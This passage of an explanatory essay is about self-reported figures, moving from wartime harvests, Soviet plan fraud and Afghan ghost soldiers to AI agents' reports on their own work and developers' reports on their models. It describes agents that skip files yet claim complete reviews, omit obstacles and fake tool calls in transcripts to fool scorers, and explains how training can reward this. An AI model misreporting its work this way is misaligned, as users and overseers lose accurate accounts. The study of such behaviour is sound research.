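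The occupation authorities and Japanese statisticians then rebuilt the system, with advice from an American mission led by Stuart Rice. Japan set up a national statistics commission and passed a Statistics Law in 1947. The agriculture ministry opened its own crop-reporting offices and moved towards measuring sampled fields, as Mahalanobis had done in Bengal. This gave the Americans and the Japanese government a harvest figure that depended less on what villages chose to declare.

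### Soviet managers and the plan

Soviet managers had the opposite incentive to Dutch farmers, because their pay and reputation depended on how much of the production plan they reported fulfilling. The Russian word for the fictional goods they added to their reports is *pripiski*. In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2009) studied 59 court cases from a crackdown in 1946–47 and 88 proven cases that Communist Party inspectors investigated between 1943 and 1962.

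Managers used several methods, some of which did not involve reporting goods that were never made. A tank factory in the Urals reported on 31 August 1943 that it had completed its August plan, although it did not finish until 15 September. That left 44 percent of the September plan undone at the end of the month. The local party secretary for the tank industry gave the director five more days. On 2 October the director reported 100.3 percent, and the factory won third prize in a national competition. The workers were indignant because they knew they had not earned it.

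In one district near Moscow, farms that were short of butter in 1958 bought 1.5 tons of dairy products in shops and warehouses and sold them to the state again. An inspector who weighed this butter would have found the full amount, so to discover the fraud he would have had to ask where the farms got it.

In Ukraine in 1960, farms received 680,000 rubles for 2,000 tons of potatoes that they promised to store until spring. By spring the farms had eaten the potatoes, and they had to pay 1.4 million rubles in compensation at the retail price. On paper, the farms had met their plan and the state had sold the potatoes at a profit, but the cities that should have received them went hungry. The farms' worsening accounts were the best clue that something was wrong.

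Statisticians compared reports, buyers signed for goods, and party and government officials supervised the managers. But local officials also looked successful when their farms and factories met the plan, and many helped with the deception. In the last days of 1960, leaders in the Urals city of Chelyabinsk signed off 36 apartment blocks as finished, although the blocks lacked floors, plaster, water, drainage and heating, and some had no roof.

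Where Harrison could measure the lie, its median size was 22 percent of the plan in court cases and 16 percent in party files. These figures come from only 39 cases, and just 5 involved less than 4 percent of the plan. Harrison infers that inspectors missed or ignored most small lies. Former Soviet officials had likewise told earlier researchers that false reporting was widespread but usually modest. The typical lie was therefore probably much smaller than 16 percent, and lying was probably much more common than the court files suggest.

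False reporting doesn't necessarily distort growth rates. If every factory overstates its output by the same 5 percent every year, reported output is too high but the reported growth rate is correct. The economist Alec Nove made this argument in 1956. Stephen Shenfield later suggested that managers lied more when plans were more ambitious, in which case reported growth would be too high whenever the leadership demanded more.

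The courts punished offenders harshly during the crackdown and sentenced four people to death. At other times, most offenders were reprimanded or lost their posts. Harrison suggests that leniency suited the leaders, because a manager who lied about meeting an impossible plan spared them from admitting the plan was a mistake.

### Hamlets in Vietnam and soldiers in Afghanistan

The United States introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System in South Vietnam in 1967 to find out how much of the countryside the government controlled. Every month an American adviser in each district graded its hamlets from A, the most secure, to E, with V for those under Viet Cong control. He could not visit them all, and often depended on what the Vietnamese district chief told him. He was also grading a programme he was there to help, and his superiors wanted to see progress.

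At the end of 1967 the system rated about 67 percent of the population as living in relatively secure areas. A few weeks later the communists attacked towns all over the country in the Tet offensive, and the figure dropped to around 60 percent. The offensive did make many places less safe, so the drop does not show how wrong the earlier figure was. Nobody can calculate an error rate for the system, because "secure" has no true value that a second team could measure. A revised version in 1970 asked advisers more factual questions and had a central computer work out the grades. The advisers did not know how the computer weighted their answers, so they could no longer choose the grade they wanted, though they could still give rosy answers.

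The United States paid most of the cost of the Afghan army and police, but Afghan units recorded who had turned up for duty. A commander who kept absent or invented men on the list could pocket their wages. The US inspector general for Afghanistan, SIGAR, found in 2015 that American and Afghan officials had little direct oversight of how units recorded attendance.

By early 2017 the US command had stopped paying the salaries of more than 30,000 suspected "ghost soldiers". In 2019 it began to take its strength figures from a payroll system that used fingerprints and other biometric data, and the reported strength fell by about 42,000. Some of the men dropped from the count may have been real soldiers whom nobody had enrolled yet. A biometric record can show that a man exists but not that he is still at his post, so the system worked better against invented soldiers than against deserters.

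### Which way the figures lean

In all these cases agents seem to have understated what the principal would take and overstated what it would reward.

| Figure | Who entered it | Main check | What a higher figure brought | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch farm output | Farmers and Louwes's organisation | Dutch inspectors | More food to hand over at official prices | About 20 percent too low from 1942, and 43 percent in 1944 |
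| Japanese harvests | Villages and ministries | Occupation staff, later sample surveys | More rice to hand over and less imported food | Probably too low, size unknown |
| Soviet output | Managers | Statisticians, buyers and party officials | Bonuses and promotion | Median of 16 to 22 percent of the plan in detected cases |
| Security of Vietnamese hamlets | American district advisers | Later, central scoring | Signs of progress | Probably too high, size unknown |
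| Afghan troop numbers | Afghan units | Biometric payroll | Wages for absent men | Too high by tens of thousands |

Five cases like these are weak evidence for a general rule, because historians write about figures that turned out to be wrong. Evidence that the same agents distorted different figures in opposite directions is more convincing. Soviet managers exaggerated their output, but in three of the party cases they had also hidden stocks from the planners. The direction similarly changed over time for the autocracies in Luis Martínez's study of night-time lights, whose growth figures became inflated only after they lost access to cheap loans for poor countries.

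The incentive can also outlast the principal who created it. Many Dutch farmers said they hid food to keep it from the Germans, and in 1942 the underground newspaper *Vrij Nederland* urged them to do so. But farmers still hid about a fifth of their output in 1946 and 1947, when their own government was enforcing the price controls. Patriotism may have eased some consciences, but high black-market prices probably mattered more.

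A principal who wants to use the pattern needs to know who gains, which may not be the person who fills in the form. The Dutch population registers are an important exception for this reason. Municipal clerks had compiled them in peacetime for ordinary purposes, and accurate entries did the clerks no harm. After the invasion, the Germans could use the registers to find people, but the clerks who kept them up to date were seldom the ones in danger.

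### When deceiving the principal is right

A principal can want the truth without having a right to it. The occupied Dutch had no duty to report their pigs honestly to Seyss-Inquart, and a better audit of Dutch farms would have made the occupation worse. Louwes's deception probably kept some food in the country. It benefited farmers, but it also harmed people, mainly the poor, the sick and the elderly in the cities, who could not pay black-market prices or cycle out to a farm.

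He deceived the Germans about food but did not resist them in everything. According to De Jong, he agreed in July 1941 to help them recruit farm workers for the conquered territories in the east. Other officials deceived the Germans much less. *Dutch officials cooperated closely with German occupiers during WWII* (NL Times, 2023) reports that the historian Gert Jan van Setten found that Dutch civil servants worked closely with the occupier.

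Honest record-keeping did the most harm when it aided the persecution of the Jews. Early in 1941 the Germans ordered the registration of all Jews in the Netherlands, and the municipal registers made the order hard to evade. By May, officials in Amsterdam's statistics office, doing their ordinary work accurately, had drawn a map of where Jews lived in the city. Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-teaching website, reproduces the map.

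Up to 75 percent of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about 40 percent of the 66,000 in Belgium and a quarter of the 320,000 in France. Good records cannot explain the whole difference, because French police also worked from official files when they arrested almost 13,000 Jews in and around Paris in July 1942. EHRI gives more weight to other causes. The German police chief in the Netherlands controlled the Dutch police, whereas the French government paused large-scale arrests after protests. The Germans had also gathered many Dutch Jewish men in labour camps and deported them with their families in October 1942. Networks that helped people hide developed later in the Netherlands than in the other two countries.

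In March 1943 a Dutch resistance group blew up part of Amsterdam's population registry and set fire to the cards, because the Germans could use them to expose forged identity papers.

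## AI agents that report on their own work

An AI agent that repairs a program may open hundreds of files, run tests and edit code for an hour before it reports back. It works through tool calls, which are requests to open a file, run a command or search for a phrase. The harness carries out each request, returns the result to the model and usually saves the whole exchange as a transcript. When the model finishes, it writes a message telling the user what it did.

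An agent's final message is its report, and the transcript contains its records. The harness logs the tool calls, so the user has a detailed record that the model did not write. A German official waiting for a Dutch harvest figure had no such record. Dai and colleagues found that harnesses lose some actions, but the transcript is usually much better evidence than the final message.

Few users read an agent's transcript, which can run to thousands of lines, and many developers hand over a task and come back only when it is finished. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the agent's report is often all a developer reads before accepting the work. Other AI agents also depend on such reports, because an agent that resumes a task in a new session has to rely on the notes from the last session.

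### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents' messages about their own work are wrong. They call a message an overclaim if it reports work that the agent's transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The definition leaves out intent. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, point out that a transcript can prove a report false, but the model may have lost track of what it had read. Without evidence of what the model judged to be true when it wrote the report, they would call the question of honesty "inconclusive".

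OverclaimBench tests AI agents on five tasks: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a company's computing infrastructure, deciding whether a payments program is ready for release, checking 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files. They asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, and their instructions put no pressure on it to exaggerate.

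Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Eight were commercial models running in their makers' own software, and four were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. Each commercial model can handle all the files for any one task at once, so lack of room does not explain why those models skipped files.

A program counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the results of a tool call. This test is lenient, because one line out of a thousand is enough. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the AI agent's final message, any saved report and the list of untouched files, and decided whether the agent had admitted leaving those files untouched.

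| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The AI agents skipped files in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent wrote a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the skipped files. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

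The calculation for the depot managers who reported no problem also works here. Before reading the message, a user should expect a 68 percent chance that the AI agent skipped something. If the message admits no gap, that chance falls only to 63 percent, even if every complete review also produced such a message, because 622 of the 988 messages without an admission came from incomplete reviews. Such a message is therefore almost no evidence that the review was complete, at least on tasks like these.

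The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10 percent of its incomplete runs, but failed to mention the gap in another 66 percent. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully stated that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had looked inside only 136 of them, and a reader would assume it had read the rest. A test that counted only false statements would have passed this message.

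AI agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that touched every file. The misses came largely from skipped reading, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83 percent of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 2 percent when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but their users knew that someone still had to review the rest.

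The exact percentages will not carry over to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they tested the designs mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The count is also strict, because if an agent searches every file for a password and finds none, all the files count as untouched even though the agent did check them for passwords.

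The judge belongs to the same family as three of the models it judged. When Smyth and colleagues had it label each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same label all eight times for 91 percent of them. That rules out much random error, but not a mistake the judge makes every time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the test.

### Adding subagents

Some AI agents can split a task among subagents, which are additional copies of a model that report back to the original agent. In a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and banned them in the other half.

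| | Subagents banned | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, since the few reviews that remained incomplete were more likely to be misleading. The last row, which follows from the other figures, is more encouraging for a user who has only a report and doesn't know whether the review was complete. Misleading reports became rarer overall because fewer reviews had gaps. But admissions also fell, from 66 to 12, so a user who relies on the AI agent to admit gaps will hear about an even smaller share of those that remain.

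Delegation also adds a step between the original record and the headline, as when Dutch ministries passed on figures from village offices. A lead AI agent may repeat what a subagent told it without checking. In one good run, Claude Fable 5 gave the files to six subagents, checked every serious finding against the source code itself, and reported all four planted defects.

### Real actions and broader claims

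OverclaimBench tests one kind of statement on artificial tasks. Yang and colleagues studied real projects, using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and AI coding agents. They looked for cases in which a user challenged a statement about the work and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims, some of which had more than one problem.

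| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", although the change had gone to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A list of 6 tasks grew to 14 after the AI agent added 4 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One component caused the missing sound, although no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The new version was "deployed and healthy", based on a check of the old one |

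The AI agents had seldom invented the work they reported. In the first example, a developer wanted an update to a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of a program. The AI agent did merge the code, pass 225 tests and upload the result. It then reported "Done", but the pull request had not been updated, because it drew on the contributor's own copy of the project and the agent had uploaded the change to the main one.

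The gap between what an agent did and the result it claims can be small. One AI agent tested whether a plug-in would start, using a stand-in for its host program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plug-in should start normally. The plug-in hung the next time the user tried to start it. An auditor faces a similar problem at a cement depot, where a supplier's genuine delivery note proves that sacks arrived but not that they are still there.

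Cases that users noticed and AI agents admitted cannot show how common false or unsupported claims are, so Yang and colleagues compared a separate random sample of 435 reports with the transcripts. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports, or 37 percent, and three or more in 57. They also lacked the evidence to judge some claims. The developers had all chosen to publish conversations from public projects, so the rate inside companies may be different.

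In the challenged cases, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time (median 5.6).

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector from GPT-6 Astra and a set of checks based on the four categories. It breaks a report into claims and compares each with the transcript. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the random sample and compared it with the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

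FaithDetector found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 percent for the simple request, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct, compared with 79 percent. At these rates, it would have caught about 420 of roughly 480 unfaithful claims and raised about 40 false alarms. The detector is far more reliable than a digit test on a ledger, probably because it can look up what happened instead of inferring it from odd-looking numbers.

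Some of the false alarms were debatable. In one case, an AI agent said that installing a package had created a file. The human annotators accepted the claim because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The scores depend on such judgments, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators and the detector may share some errors.

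### Obstacles left out

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped a plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. One reason was that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the model failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, substantially reduced these omissions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding that the new models otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

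The effect of the instructions suggests that a user can get better reports just by explicitly asking the agent to report obstacles. It also means that report quality depends on the harness as well as the model, so a developer who runs GPT-6.2 Astra in other software may need to add similar instructions. Tests that look only for false statements would miss these omissions. Xiao and colleagues, for example, exclude omissions from their definition of an honesty bug to keep its boundary clear.

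### Why training can reward the appearance of work

Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning. A grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader sees only the final message, an agent that reports doing a review gets the same score whether or not it did one.

Suppose a grader gives 10 points for a report of a complete review and 6 for a report that admits to covering only 60 of 100 files. An AI agent that tries to read every file runs out of time in one attempt out of five and gets nothing, so it averages 8 points. An agent that reads 60 files and claims to have read 100 always gets 10, so training will favour the false claim. If the grader reads a share c of the transcripts and gives no points when it finds a false claim, the false claim averages 10(1 − c) points. Trying to read every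 file then scores higher than the false claim only if the grader reads more than 20 percent of the transcripts, and admitting to partial coverage scores higher only if the grader reads more than 40 percent.

Leon Lang and colleagues proved a general result about this in 2024. A grader who sees only part of the work will overestimate some attempts and underestimate others, so for any way of behaving

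average score = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Training selects the behaviour with the highest average score. If that behaviour is worse than the best one available, the grader must overestimate it more than the best one or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, as when an AI agent hides error messages. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent wastes effort proving how well it works, for example by printing long logs that nobody wants.

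The theorem describes training that maximises the score perfectly, so it cannot predict how often real models will mislead people. Later evidence suggests that the problem does occur. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators but not correspondingly more correct. They also report that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders who rewarded attempts that looked successful.

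Claims of success can mislead AI graders too. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict the results of tool calls. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

OpenAI tried to correct the problem by rewarding models in training for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, but were still misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The training may still have had some effect, because a model could learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped the boring parts of a possible one.

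Smyth and colleagues did not test what causes overclaiming, and they offer a second explanation. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always finished them, a model that learned to do the work and one that learned to report it as done would have behaved identically in training and differed only later, on longer tasks. In that case, showing graders the transcripts would not help unless the training also included tasks that models tend to leave unfinished.

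Graders who read transcripts also need to know who can write to those transcripts. Smyth and colleagues recount that, after a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents, the evaluation group METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had expected the scorer to look at the transcripts.

### When one AI model checks another

Few people have time to read transcripts, but a second AI model can read them instead. If both are copies of the same model, the second is likely to miss what the first missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading how independent such a check is instead of calling it independent or not.

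They use a formula from survey sampling. Suppose n auditors each miss a defect with probability p, and the misses of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide). The share of auditors who miss the defect then has a variance of p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. For m independent auditors it would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the n auditors amount to:

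m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that when an auditor comes from the same model family as the AI agent it audits, 90 percent of the auditor's misses come from weaknesses the two share. If each misses 10 percent of defects, the correlation between their misses is about 0.89, and together they are equivalent to 1.06 independent opinions. Out of 1,000 defects, the agent misses 100. The auditor finds about 10 of those, whereas an independent auditor with the same miss rate would find 90.

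Using models from different companies helps, but less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation between judges of about 0.44. Those judges were rating text, though, and correlations in audits may differ.

It is also unclear how many defects a large panel of similar models would catch. If the models share a blind spot, adding members won't help catch the defects in it. If some defects are just harder to spot than others, each extra member still has some chance of finding them. With a 10 percent miss rate and a correlation of 0.44, a panel of nine would miss about 4.6 percent of defects in the first case but 0.9 percent in the second. Testing pairs of models cannot distinguish the two cases, so the tests would need panels of at least three.

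Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three properties. "Principal" here means whoever controls the auditor, and "substrate" means the technical parts an AI system depends on, such as its model, tools and hosting.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what do the two systems share? | Evidence: who could have falsified it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI agent or its operators | The same model, instructions and tools | The AI agent, which wrote it |
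| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Some tools or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it signed the record |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No AI component, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route | Only someone who broke the protected hardware that produced it |

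An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Even if a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit gets 0 if the auditor runs the same model as the AI agent on the agent's own account of its work. An auditor who cannot find out which model the agent uses gets at most 1 for substrate.

To see how much the grades might matter, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how often different audits would find and report a fault that the AI agent had missed. An internal team using a second AI agent from the same family and the provider's logs would report 5.9 percent of the faults that such logs can reveal, but would never detect an operator who rewrote the logs. An outside firm using the same model family with better-protected logs would report at least 8.9 percent of every kind of fault, and an internal team with a different substrate and the best records would report at least 51.6 percent.

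These numbers come from a mathematical model, not from real audits. The 5.9 percent is the product of a 9.9 percent chance that the second AI agent notices the fault and an assumed 60 percent chance that the team reports it. Other plausible assumptions give results from 2 to 15.7 percent. The model also leaves out false alarms and testing that the human auditors do themselves. Still, the result is a good reason to ask which AI model an outside auditor uses before paying extra for the auditor's independence.

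Judging by the lowest grade alone can also mislead. The internal team with the different substrate gets a 1 that way, but in the model it does better than an audit graded 2 on all three, which reports as few as 45.8 percent of some kinds of fault. A principal should therefore ask for all three grades.

### A report that carries its evidence

An AI agent's report is much easier to check if each statement comes with its supporting record. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent claiming success should name the version the claim concerns, the test conditions, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. For the plug-in that hung, they suggest reporting that it started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in and adding, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

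A report on a software repair might look like this.

| Statement | Supporting record | Who writes the record | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| I opened 180 of the 221 files | List of files whose text reached the model | Harness | The other 41 files, named in a list |
| All 225 tests passed on version 3f2a | Full test output | Test program | Anything the tests don't cover |
| The repair is in the pull request | The pull request's page, showing version 3f2a | Code-hosting site | Whether the live service uses it |
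| The old error no longer appears | None | None | Everything, since nobody has restarted the service |

The third column matters most. A count of opened files is self-compiled if the AI agent types it. OverclaimBench used a program to count the files, and a harness could easily print a similar count under every final message. When a lot depends on the answer, the records also need protection from later changes, and someone has to confirm they are complete, as in Zhao's email case.

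A genuine record may cover less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that checks web pages for changes by hashing each one. The service stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, so for some very long pages the hash was correct but covered only the beginning. They recommend that every important record state whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

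*Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a notebook shared by people and AI agents, in which every figure must come from a program's output and be labeled with the data it covers. In one project that used the notebook, two experiments were each reported to have answered 20 out of 20 questions. A later audit found that only 14 answers in one and 12 in the other were based on evidence. After a repair, both experiments reached 18, and the earlier figures stayed in the notebook alongside the new ones.

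Statements about how an AI agent works internally need records from the software itself. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) ran a chatbot companion called Lita with nine colleagues for about a month. Lita was supposed to build up a picture of each user and another of how the conversations had changed Lita. It never combined new observations with old ones in either picture, because the program looked for spaces between words and Japanese doesn't use them. Users still rated Lita's memory above the middle of the scale, since a simpler store of facts about them worked. Ikeda and Ishikawa found the fault only by examining the logs and the code.

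Demanding evidence for every statement could encourage AI agents to say less. Yang and colleagues warn that a scoring system that punishes only false claims will favour omission. The user can prevent this by listing the required items before the work starts and asking the agent to mark each as done, not done or unknown. A blank then means the agent skipped that item.

Claude Opus 5 came close to this format in one of its OverclaimBench runs. It reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, listed how many came from each folder, and described the 113 unread proofs in the largest folder as the main gap in its review. According to the transcript, it had opened all 74. It found two of the three planted errors, and its user knew to check the largest folder for more.

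The user can then check a few statements at random. If 4 of the 40 statements in a report are false, checking 10 at random gives a 70 percent chance of finding at least one false statement. This takes a few minutes if each statement links to its record, but could take hours if the user has to search the transcript for each one.

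## AI developers that report on their own models

A user who doubts an AI agent's report can usually open the transcript. Someone who doubts the company that built the agent has nothing similar to open, because the test results, training logs and internal messages stay on the company's servers. Governments and the public mostly rely on four kinds of document that developers write about themselves:

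- A system card accompanies a new model and gives test results on its abilities and behaviour.
- A risk report argues how likely the company's models are to cause a catastrophe, and may cover models that only employees can use.
- A safety framework sets out which abilities would call for stronger precautions, and what those precautions would be.
- An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong.

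The developer usually chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the summary. Outside groups test some models too, on terms they have agreed with the developer.

Developers do publish embarrassing facts. Anthropic issued a 186-page risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security aspects, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the document moderately reassuring, on the assumption that Anthropic had not left out the worst. Readers cannot test that assumption, just as Milgrom's buyer could not test the claim "I have reported everything I know".

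A developer's strongest evidence about its own model can be the hardest to publish. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed a jump in the abilities of its Mythos Preview model to human researchers, not to help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that these interviews were its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

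### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit evaluation group, examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. If each model helps build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

METR's staff spent 12 August to 29 October estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the information it received, which included test scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, headcounts, staff surveys and the amount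 of code written. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

METR received far more information than outsiders normally get, but nearly all of it was what financial auditors call "information produced by the entity." Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data and doing analysis for METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it did not re-measure their scores.

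METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts models that took different tests on one scale by estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. METR plotted Anthropic's models by date and compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it.

Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards. Progress would then be 1.9 times as fast, which is the ratio METR found. This ratio also depends on the baseline. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal pace was 13 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.5. METR names a slow early period as one reason its estimate might be too high.

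| Basis | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| The judgment of most of METR's team, from all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of models. Most of the alternatives in the second row fitted the data about equally well. METR said the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

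Employees gave a much higher estimate in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were right for the tasks employees had in mind, it would be compatible with METR's estimate. If AI did half of the work on a new model 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would take 54 percent as long, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

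METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

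METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of what it had seen but could not discuss. Among these items, Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters because it bears on whether progress will keep accelerating. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times as it received more detailed information.

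Readers can check the scores of released models on public tests and fit the trend themselves. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress has otherwise stayed the same. The main evidence for a lasting change of pace comes from unreleased models, which nobody outside the developer can test.

For the rest, readers have to trust METR. Several facts count in its favour. It published the disagreements within its team, and thezvi notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. It also disclosed that one member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could lose it future access to companies. It relies on the company for data, although it does not depend on it for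 a fee, unlike the auditors of Gujarat's factories.

METR could reach a conclusion because it saw the evidence. A financial auditor whose client withheld this much evidence from her would have to qualify or disclaim her opinion. The public, however, can't check the reasoning that led METR from the evidence to "about twice".

### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. It suggested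 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have guessed 1.3 and would not have known that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible. The depot manager's selective summary worked the same way.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR had some data that wasn't available when the report was written in the summer, but the 1.97 figure came from numbers that Anthropic already had in August.

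The difference affects Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thinks it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

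This was METR's second complaint about how Anthropic argued from its evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it found inadequate support for the report's conclusion about automated research. A staff survey that Anthropic cited was too small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions poorly.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR's November findings the day they appeared. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as the right decision for now. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against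 its policy.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Expectations are even harder for outsiders to test than measurements. The statement settled which precautions apply, but not whether METR was right about the summer.

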